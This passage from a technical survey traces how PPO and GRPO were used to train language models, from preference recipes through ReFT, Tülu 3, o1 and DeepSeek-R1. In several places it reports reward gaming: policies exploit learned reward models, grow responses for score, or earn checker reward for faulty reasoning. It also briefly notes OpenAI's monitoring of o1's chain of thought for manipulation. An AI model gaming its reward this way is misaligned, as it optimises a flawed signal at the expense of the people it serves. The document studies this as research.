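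Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs failed, both of them the over-optimized runs described earlier. Because they had the highest reward, anyone choosing a final model by reward alone would have picked one of them. The 1-billion-parameter reward model may be part of the cause. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of pairs, which is below chance, compared with 73 and 77 percent for the two larger reward models.

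PPO's summaries were longer than the supervised model's, and GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often, but PPO still did better at every length the team compared. PPO had a limited effect on word choice, and most tokens in the trained 1-billion-parameter models' summaries were the ones to which the original Pythia model gave the highest probability. The exceptions were mainly at the beginning and end of the summaries.

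### Which tricks mattered in other studies

Reproducing a recipe shows that its details work together, but not which ones are necessary. Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, tested the details separately on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. With a plain version of PPO, the reward kept rising and the losses converged normally while the responses got worse. The policy had found patterns that earned high scores, and its responses became longer and more predictable. The team therefore recommends watching the KL divergence, response length and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model) instead of the reward.

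| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Training took much the same course as without it |
| Normalizing rewards and clipping extreme values | More stable training |
| Doing the same to advantages | Similar effect, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty in the reward | Critical for stability in long runs |
| Entropy bonus | No clear benefit over the KL penalty; a 10% change in one threshold made training fail |
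| Different PPO clip ranges | Little effect |
| Limiting the size of the whole gradient | No clear difference |
| Training the value network before PPO | More stable training |
| Skipping supervised training of the policy | Failed, with a severe loss of language ability |

The small effect of the clip range fits the measurements from the Adam experiment. If only 0.5 to 2 percent of tokens reach the clipping limit, its exact value cannot matter much, whereas the KL penalty applies to every token.

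The team combined the tricks it favored into a version called PPO-max. It normalizes rewards with running statistics and clips them before applying the KL penalty, trains the value network for a while before PPO begins, and uses InstructGPT's pretraining loss to limit the damage to other abilities. For the English model, human judges preferred PPO-max on 62 percent of harmful prompts and the supervised model on 5 percent. On ordinary requests for help, the figures were 44 and 30 percent.

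Most of the evidence about individual tricks is weaker than these comparisons, because it consists of training curves from one model size on a subset of the Chinese data. The team stopped many runs before they reached their best results. The team also focused on stability, which does not guarantee a better final model.

*AlpacaFarm*, from Stanford, compared whole methods instead. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers simulated labelers by prompting OpenAI's models in 13 different ways and randomly reversing a quarter of the choices. They also collected human labels to check the results. With the human labels, PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 44 to 55 percent. Best-of-1024 sampling reached 51 percent, and supervised training on the best of many samples reached 46. Some of PPO's gain may have come from length. Its responses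 were more than twice as long as the supervised model's, and the judges favored longer ones.

The simulation also suggests that inconsistent labels contribute to over-optimization by leaving errors in the reward model that PPO can exploit. With human labels or the noisy simulated ones, the policy's win rate rose and then fell while its reward kept increasing. The best policy trained on the noisy simulated labels came from step 40 of 390. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which were much more consistent, the win rate did not fall.

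*AlpacaFarm* started from OpenAI's 2019 code but changed several settings. It set λ to 1, which removed bootstrapping from its advantage estimates. The two reproductions had used 0.95, and Zheng and colleagues had used 0.9. It initialized the value network from the reward model. It also whitened advantages over the whole batch, because whitening them within small minibatches had made training unstable. The two reproductions did not have this problem because each of their batches was a single minibatch.

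### The disagreement about reward scaling

These studies report conflicting results on rescaling rewards. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, report that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation significantly improved performance, as long as they did not subtract the mean. Zheng and colleagues found that this scaling made no real difference. In the 2024 summarization runs, whitening the rewards lowered the win rate and made summaries shorter, but policies trained with and without it did about equally well when compared at the same summary length.

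Part of the confusion is that these are different operations. In the earlier example, the rewards have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.258. For a reward of 1.2, whitening with the mean kept gives 0.05, dividing by the standard deviation gives 4.65, and full normalization gives −1.55.

The effect of rescaling rewards also depends on whether the code does it before or after adding the KL penalty. Rescaling only the reward model's score changes its balance with the penalty. Halving the scores while β stays at 0.05 has the same effect on that balance as doubling β to 0.1. Rescaling the total reward, penalty included, should have a limited effect. If every reward doubles and the value network's predictions double too, the advantages also double, and advantage whitening removes the change. PPO-max rescales the score before adding the penalty, while OpenAI's 2019 code whitens the sum.

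The formula for whitening also suggests why the summaries got shorter. It can be rewritten as

$$r' = \frac{r}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

The second term is the same for every token. When the average reward is positive and σ is below 1, this term is negative, so each additional token slightly lowers the total reward. Suppose every response in a batch has 50 tokens and scores 4.5, with no KL penalty. The mean reward per token is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.63. Whitening raises the score's contribution from 4.5 to 7.1 and subtracts 0.053 at every token. A policy can then increase its reward by writing shorter responses. This effect would not have appeared in the 2019 style tasks, because every sampled continuation had exactly 24 tokens.

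None of these studies independently varied the type of scaling, where it was applied relative to the KL penalty, and the response length, so their results do not support a general rule for or against scaling.

### Libraries built for preferences, reused for reasoning

Most of these details reached later projects through software libraries. According to Havrilla and colleagues, TRL began as a PyTorch version of OpenAI's 2019 work. Their own library, trlX, was designed for preference training of models ranging from small ones on a single GPU to those with more than 70 billion parameters. To save memory, it lets the policy, value network and reference model share frozen layers. In a sentiment task, the team could freeze about half of a model's layers without lowering the highest reward it reached. On harder tasks, freezing layers also reduced drift, in some cases enough to make the KL penalty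 unnecessary.

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a library that spreads PPO's four networks over different GPUs and generates text with specialized software. The library trained on a batch of prompts 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as a tuned version of Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. It includes many of the details above, such as reading scores at the end token, normalizing rewards and advantages, and initializing the value network from the reward model. It also freezes the policy at the start of training while the value network learns, much as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

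The fourth library, *verl*, is the public version of HybridFlow, which Sheng and colleagues presented as a framework for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured speedups of 1.5 to 20 times over earlier systems. The library is now described more broadly, as a general reinforcement learning library for language models.

Most of this software remains usable when an answer checker replaces the reward model, because the program still has to generate responses, compute token probabilities and update a large network. In 2025, several groups used verl to reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on checkable problems without a supervised stage first. TinyZero was a small-scale reproduction, Logic-RL used about 2,000 logic puzzles, and SimpleRL-Zoo applied the approach to a range of open models. DAPO, a modified training method, and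 DeepScaleR, which lengthened the model's context in stages, also ran on verl. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey of models that write long chains of reasoning, lists OpenRLHF among the frameworks that helped others replicate such training. Reasoning projects do not seem to have adopted trlX.

Projects could use a library built for PPO without training with PPO. DeepScaleR used GRPO, which has no value network, and verl supports both methods. TRL has moved further from PPO. As of 2026, its documentation marks the PPO trainer as experimental, while the stable methods listed in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* announcement include GRPO and direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Hugging Face decides which methods become stable by weighing how much people use them against the effort of maintaining them, so the experimental label does not mean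 that PPO trains worse models.

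## ReFT and Tülu 3: checked answers in place of a reward model

In the preference recipes, models trained with PPO learned to exploit the reward model. For a math problem with a known answer, a short program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. Several groups tried this in 2024, when models still wrote fairly short solutions, and kept most of the rest of PPO.

### ReFT: practice on the same questions

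GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, has about 7,500 training questions, usually with one worked solution each. A question can be solved in many ways, but supervised training repeatedly shows the model only one. In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the model write its own solutions to the same questions and rewarded those with the right answer.

The team, at ByteDance, began with a warm-up, normally two passes of supervised training on solutions that GPT-3.5 had written. This gave the model enough skill to get some answers right. PPO then used only the questions and final answers. The team trained separate models to write solutions in prose and as short Python programs, whose output was the answer. The reward, given at the end of the solution, was

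$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it is a number, but the wrong one} \\ 0 & \text{if the checker finds no answer.} \end{cases}$$

The 0.1 reward gives a model that rarely succeeds something to learn from, but it helped only a little. Removing it lowered accuracy on GSM8K with programs from 75.3 to 74.4 percent.

Much of the setup came from the 2019 recipe, including a value head on the policy's transformer and a clip range of 0.2. A separate value network learned faster at first but ended at 75.2 percent, no better than the shared one, and roughly doubled the memory and computation. The 2020 summarization team found a clear advantage for separate networks, but on a different task and measure.

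The paper gives λ as 1 and γ as 0.95, citing Ziegler and colleagues, who used 0.95 for λ and 1 for γ. The paper probably swaps the two symbols, since it also calls λ the discount factor for rewards. If the discount factor were really 0.95, a reward of 1 at the end of a 100-token solution would count for only 0.006 at the first token.

β was 0.05 for prose and 0.01 for programs. When the team set it to 0 in a run with programs, the policy collapsed and accuracy fell to zero.

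The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K's test questions for two models of about 7 billion parameters. In offline self-training, the warmed-up model wrote 100 solutions to each question, and the team retrained on up to 10 of the correct ones along with the original data. Online self-training sampled new solutions at every step, as PPO does, but learned only from the correct ones and the original solutions.

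| | Galactica, prose | Galactica, programs | Code Llama, prose | Code Llama, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 42.7 | 58.8 | 43.6 | 63.7 |
| Offline self-training | 42.6 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 68.0 |
| Online self-training | 47.8 | 62.9 | 44.7 | 67.9 |
| ReFT | 48.1 | 68.9 | 53.3 | 75.3 |

ReFT gained 5 to 12 points over supervised training without any new questions. Luong and colleagues attribute its lead over online self-training partly to the wrong answers, which PPO uses to make bad solutions less likely. That is plausible, but online self-training also had no KL penalty, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences. Early attempts with direct preference optimization (DPO) did about as well as offline self-training.

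An answer checker can also reward bad reasoning. One question in MathQA, a multiple-choice dataset, asks for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. The model incorrectly multiplied them to get 344, halved that to 172, and then chose the option for 198. That option was correct, so the faulty solution earned the full reward. ReFT raised Galactica's accuracy with prose solutions by less than 0.1 point on the multiple-choice version, compared with 5 points on a version that asked for the number itself. For Code Llama, the two gains were 4.1 and 4.9 points, so lucky guesses do not seem to have hurt every model equally.

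### PPO against expert iteration

Expert iteration repeats self-training over several rounds. In each round, the model samples many solutions, a program keeps the correct ones, and supervised training on those produces the model for the next round. The method uses no value network, clipping or KL penalty. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama 2 models in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*.

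For expert iteration, the team sampled 96 solutions per question, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and restarted from the pretrained model in each round. For PPO, they sampled 1,024 solutions at a time, four per question, and trained on each batch four times. The reward was 1 for a correct answer. The policy and value function shared a transformer, but the value function had four layers of its own, and the team blocked its gradients from reaching the shared layers. Training was unstable without these two changes.

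The table gives results on GSM8K. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right with a single answer. The last two columns show the share of questions for which at least one of 96 samples was correct.

| | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 13B | Any of 96 correct, 7B | Any of 96 correct, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Then PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
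| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |

When the researchers skipped supervised training on worked solutions, PPO scored 1 point higher than expert iteration on GSM8K. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, expert iteration scored 14 points higher with the smaller model and 18 with the larger. PPO reached its best accuracy on GSM8K within about 60,000 samples. Expert iteration used about ten times as many, but both methods took about a day because PPO needed more memory and ran more slowly.

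Havrilla and colleagues thought the main reason PPO did not perform best was that neither method explored much. After two passes of supervised training, the 7B model produced at least one correct answer in 96 samples on 76 percent of questions. PPO from that checkpoint raised that figure to 80 percent and single-answer accuracy from 36 to 43 percent. PPO therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. Adding rewards for intermediate steps that matched a reference solution slightly lowered accuracy, probably because it discouraged other ways of reaching the answer.

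Another of their explanations is that PPO's clip and KL penalty limit how far the policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, and this protection matters less with a reliable checker. That fits with earlier studies of preference training, which had found PPO better than methods like expert iteration. They also pointed out that writing a solution involves no outside randomness, which favors simple imitation, whereas PPO often does best in unpredictable environments. This explains the contrast with preference training less well, because adding a token to a text is just as predictable there.

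The policy still needed a KL penalty, with a β of about 0.05, and collapsed after a hundred or so updates without it. Havrilla and colleagues suspected that the odd style of the solutions was the cause, since they mixed broken English with calculations inside special tags. Bai and colleagues, who had thought the penalty might be unnecessary, were training on ordinary dialogue.

ReFT's clear lead over self-training does not quite contradict these results. Its offline baseline sampled solutions in only one round, while expert iteration used several. ReFT also ran PPO for 300 passes through the questions, or about 2.2 million solutions, far beyond the point where PPO peaked in the other study. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training web-browsing agents, agrees with ReFT's result and reports that filtering and retraining tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

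### Tülu 3: one reward for math and instructions

In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3, a family of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, along with the training data and code. Nathan Lambert led the project. Training had three stages: supervised training, DPO, and PPO on problems with checkable answers. The team called the last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and others adopted the name.

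This stage used about 30,000 prompts. Roughly half were math problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The rest were requests with a constraint that code can test, such as a minimum number of words.

1. The policy wrote one response.
2. A program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one, or tested whether the response met the constraint.
3. A correct response earned 10 and a wrong one 0. The team chose 10 in pilot runs and did not tune it further.
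4. A response without an end token received −10.
5. The program subtracted the KL penalty, estimated advantages with λ = 0.95 and whitened them.
6. PPO took four gradient steps on each batch of 224 responses.

The penalty in step 4 is more reliable here than in the summarization recipe. There, a weak policy's finished responses could score below the fixed −1, so the policy could raise its reward by never finishing. With checked answers, a finished response never scores below 0 before the KL penalty.

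Tülu 3 still had a reward model, trained on general preference comparisons, but used it during RLVR only to initialize the value network. In a test on GSM8K, this gave higher accuracy, and a higher average over all benchmarks, than initializing the value network from the DPO model. The result is a little surprising, because the reward model was trained to predict what people prefer, while the value network had to predict whether an answer would be correct. Adding the reward model's scores to the checked reward gave worse results than using the checked reward alone.

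The team tried β values of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Lower values let the policy drift further, and the average benchmark score generally fell as the divergence grew, even while the checked reward on the training prompts rose. Over-optimization therefore still occurred with an exact check of the answer, and the policy could lose abilities that the check did not cover.

These values of β are similar to ReFT's, but the penalty was much weaker relative to the reward, which was 10 times as large for a correct answer. In ReFT, 20 nats of divergence cancelled the reward for a correct prose solution, and 100 nats cancelled it for a correct program. In Tülu 3, cancelling the reward took between 100 and 1,000 nats.

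Ai2's public model page, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B*, lists the PPO settings, and the companion page for the next version gives scores for every stage and size. The table shows the scores before and after RLVR. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable constraints.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
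| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

Most of the gains were small. The exception was the 405-billion-parameter model's 7.4-point gain on MATH, which Ai2 (2025) took as a sign that RLVR helps larger models more. But the DPO stage had lowered that model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so nearly half of the gain made up for the earlier drop.

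### Tülu 3.1: the same stage with GRPO

Ai2 released a new 8B version on 12 February 2025, according to its *Welcome to Open Instruct*. It started from the same DPO model and repeated only the last stage of training, with GRPO in place of PPO. The new model's page, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*, says the switch removed the need for a reward model. In practice, the switch removed the value network, which was the only part of training that still used the reward model.

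| | Tülu 3 8B, PPO | Tülu 3.1 8B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per batch | 224 | 768 (16 for each of 48 prompts) |
| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷, falling linearly | 5 × 10⁻⁷, constant |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| β | 0.1 to 0.01 tried | 0.01 |
| Reward without an end token | −10 | 0 |
| Responses sampled | 100,000 | About 1.47 million |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 90.0 |
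| MATH | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 85.5 | 81.2 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.8 | 66.3 |

The new version did better on every benchmark in the comparison except safety. The team also tuned other settings and sampled almost 15 times as many responses, so how much of the improvement came from GRPO is unclear. The safety score had already dropped from 87.2 to 85.5 under PPO, and neither run rewarded safe behavior.

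The same question came up with OLMo 2, a model family that Ai2 trained from scratch. *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, part of the documentation for Ai2's training code, reports that GRPO produced a better 7B model than the original PPO run. The developers suspect that PPO did worse because its value network started from a general reward model instead of one trained to predict correct answers. If they are right, PPO might have matched GRPO with a better starting point for the value network. This is compatible with the Tülu 3 test, which showed only that a general reward model was a better starting point than the DPO model. *Recent reasoning research*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, also warns against seeing GRPO as a special algorithm, since it derives from PPO and many leading laboratories were using something else.

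### What a 0-or-1 reward makes unnecessary

A checker removes the need to collect comparisons, train a reward model on them, and update it as the policy changes. It also removes the need for score normalization, because a reward of 0 or 1 means the same thing in every run, whereas a learned score has an arbitrary zero point and an uncertain scale. If a policy solves 30 percent of its problems, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, with no need to measure the starting model first. Apart from the KL penalty, the value network now simply predicts the probability that the response will end in a correct answer.

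The size of the reward still matters in PPO because it determines the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each prompt's group of responses, so the scale of the reward cancels out. In an example from Ai2's documentation, one of five responses is correct, and the advantages are the same whether it earns 1, 10 or 11.

This causes a problem for partial rewards like ReFT's 0.1. If all five responses are wrong and only one contains a number, GRPO would reinforce that response as strongly as a single correct answer in a group where the others scored zero. Ai2's developers ran into this problem with a reward for correct formatting. On problems the model could not solve, response lengths fluctuated and training became unstable. Their code now gives credit for the answer only if the format is right, and by default gives none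 for format alone.

The baseline and the clip have the same purposes as before. The KL penalty was essential in both early 2024 studies, even though their rewards came from known answers.

A checker also makes it harder to learn from failed attempts. A reward model can prefer one failed attempt to another, but a checker gives 0 to both a near miss and gibberish. If a policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, there is an 85 percent chance that 16 attempts will all fail, leaving no success to reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, describes the main difficulty as shifting from estimating the reward to exploring a huge space of responses. It treats checked rewards as an addition to human feedback, which is still necessary where quality depends on taste or context. Tülu 3 used both, with a preference stage first and the checker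 afterwards.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Two months before Tülu 3, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt per problem, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

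OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the improvement to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that used training data very efficiently. The company wrote that this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. Its accuracy on AIME kept rising as reinforcement learning compute increased on a logarithmic scale, and it also rose with more time to think. Havrilla and colleagues had seen progress level off after tens of thousands of samples, so whatever OpenAI did got past that limit.

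OpenAI did not say whether it trained o1 with PPO or another algorithm, whether it used a value network or a KL penalty, or whether the rewards came from checked answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an independent study of o1 published the next month, notes that the exact details were not public. OpenAI did say that it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of, for example, manipulating the user, and it said this requires the model to express its thoughts freely.

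## DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1: training without a value network

Ai2's switch from PPO to GRPO in early 2025 was part of a wider move away from value networks. Two papers from February 2024 had already dropped them, one for preference training and the other, DeepSeekMath, for mathematics. DeepSeek later used GRPO, the method from DeepSeekMath, to train DeepSeek-R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, and unlike OpenAI it published the details.

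### What a strong starting model makes unnecessary

PPO was designed for policies that start from random weights, where the gradient is very noisy. A fine-tuned language model starts much closer to good behavior. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that this makes most of PPO's components unnecessary for preference training. They found that after the first token of a response, a supervised fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters gave its most likely next token about 60 percent of the probability at each step. The top 16 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, held more than 90 percent. They reasoned that with so few likely tokens, the gradient is already fairly stable, so there is little to gain from accepting bias to reduce its variance.

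To test this, they ran PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase in λ. At λ = 1, there is no bootstrapping and the value network serves only as a baseline.

Removing the clip also made little difference to training. The clip acted on less than 5 percent of the loss on average, close to the 0.5 to 2 percent of tokens that Huang and colleagues had measured. But the team took only two gradient steps per batch, which limited how far the policy could drift, so the result may not hold for recipes with more steps.

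Ahmadian and colleagues then simplified further and treated the whole response as one action, so that all its tokens share one advantage. This is REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992. As a baseline they tried a moving average of all past rewards, and then a better one that needs several responses to the same prompt. For response $i$ out of $k$, the leave-one-out advantage is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j,$$

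where $R$ is the score minus the KL penalty. The baseline is the average reward of the other responses. Since a response's own reward does not enter its baseline, the gradient stays unbiased. With two responses, each is the other's baseline, and the update makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely in proportion to the difference in reward. The method is called RLOO, for REINFORCE leave-one-out.

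The table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred each method's responses to the reference responses, in percent.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Value network with λ = 1, no ratio or clip | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
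| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The step from PPO to the second row gained 3 to 20 points, while replacing the value network with a simple moving average gained only 0.3 to 3. Since removing the clip had made little difference, bootstrapping probably caused most of PPO's shortfall, and the value network was just no help as a baseline.

PPO may also have been a weak baseline here. The Llama model trained with PPO averaged 16.5 tokens per dialogue response, compared with 60.6 for the one trained with RLOO using four responses per prompt, and the team tried only two learning rates for PPO. They did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones or study over-optimization.

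### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. DeepSeek dropped the value network because it is usually about as large as the policy, which takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when the only score comes at the last one.

For each question, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them, and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

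$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

It then maximizes PPO's clipped objective with a KL term subtracted. For one token, this is

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t},$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$ of response $i$, and $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. GRPO adds this up over the tokens of each response, divides by the response's length, and averages the results over the group. (The division by length later drew criticism for favoring long wrong answers.)

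If the policy answers a question four times and a checker gives the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward minus group mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| GRPO advantage | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 0.667 | −0.667 | −0.667 | 0.667 |

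If response 1 contains a mistake that it later corrects, GRPO makes both the mistake and the correction more likely, because both have an advantage of 1. PPO's value network could in principle give them different advantages. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group adds nothing to the policy gradient.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. If $u$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the penalty is

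$$D = u - \log u - 1.$$

In the earlier example with the response ", he would", the plain log-ratios were −0.332, −0.043 and 0.635. The new estimates are 0.062, 0.001 and 0.165. They are never negative, and over many sampled tokens they average to the same KL divergence. Unlike the plain log-ratio, $D$ pulls the policy toward the reference model when a program differentiates it in the loss. Its gradient is $(1-u)\nabla \log \pi$. Minimizing $D$ therefore makes "would" less likely, because the policy gives that word a higher probability than the reference model does. It makes the comma more likely, because the policy gives it a lower probability.

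This change also keeps the penalty out of the advantages, which in GRPO depend only on the scores.

GRPO keeps the rest of PPO, including the probability ratio for each token, the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the option of several updates per batch, and the reference model. When the reward comes from a model, GRPO needs three networks instead of PPO's four.

DeepSeek's first GRPO run used a learned reward model, although the method later became closely associated with rewards based on checking answers. The run trained on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 responses to each. The policy took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. Accuracy rose from the supervised model's 82.9 percent to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH. It also rose on Chinese benchmarks outside the training questions, for example from 84.6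 to 88.8 percent on CMATH. These results show that GRPO improved the supervised model, but they don't compare GRPO with PPO.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it, so the advantage can vary within a response.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released two reasoning models trained with GRPO. A peer-reviewed version of the paper about them, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. The settings below come from a later version of the paper, which gives more detail than most companies publish.

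The first model, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek skipped supervised training because it suspected that human-written reasoning would limit the model's exploration. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

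| Setting | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Supervised model, 7B | Pretrained model, 671B |
| Reward | Learned reward model | Answer and format checks |
| Responses per question | 64 | 16 |
| Responses per gradient step | 1,024 | 512 |
| Gradient steps per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
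| β | 0.04 | 0.001 |

Training ran for 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million responses. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy. The KL penalty therefore slowed the policy's drift but, unlike in InstructGPT, did not tie it to the original model.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one answer per problem, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, compared with 74 percent for o1. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. Responses grew to thousands of tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait".

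Reinforcement learning probably built on habits the base model already had. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH problems, and it reconsidered its work in a fair number of responses. R1-Zero did so more often, but the responses in which it did were not necessarily more accurate than its other responses. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

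R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated supervised training with GRPO.

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It ran GRPO with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It repeated supervised training with a mixture of reasoning and general data.
4. It ran GRPO for another 1,700 steps on reasoning and general prompts.

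The table shows the scores after each stage. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare chat responses.

| | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

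In stage 4, DeepSeek again used learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using DeepSeek-V3's preferences between them. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps because longer training with them led the policy to exploit the reward model, which had also happened with the earlier preference recipes.

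The clip range in stage 2 was 10, compared with 0.2 in most earlier recipes. A range of 10 limits the probability ratio to between −9 and 11. The ratio cannot be negative, so only the upper limit has any effect, and only when a token has become more than 11 times as likely. DeepSeek reports that a smaller range cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one could make training unstable. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that clipping rarely took effect, but they took two gradient steps per batch and DeepSeek took 16, so its policy could change more within a batch.

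According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

### DeepSeek's comparison with PPO

DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ at 1 it came close. The same comparison appears in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which presents the scores only as a graph.

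This result agrees with the λ test in *Back to Basics*, even though that test used a learned reward and this one used a math benchmark. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6 percent in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier, so that advantage depends almost entirely on the value network's predictions.

DeepSeek still preferred GRPO, because PPO needed this tuning and memory for a second large network. It added that values are especially hard to predict in long reasoning, where the model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. It also thought PPO's KL penalty might discourage long responses, because the penalty accumulates over the tokens.

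The comparison covers one fairly small model and one task, so it cannot establish which method is better for a model like R1. But it suggests that PPO's main problem was combining an inaccurate value network with a λ setting that made PPO rely on it.

### VinePPO: checking the value network

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) measured how inaccurate value networks are. Because a language model can continue from any unfinished solution, the researchers estimated the true value at a given point by having the policy finish the solution 256 times and taking the share of correct answers. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.03.

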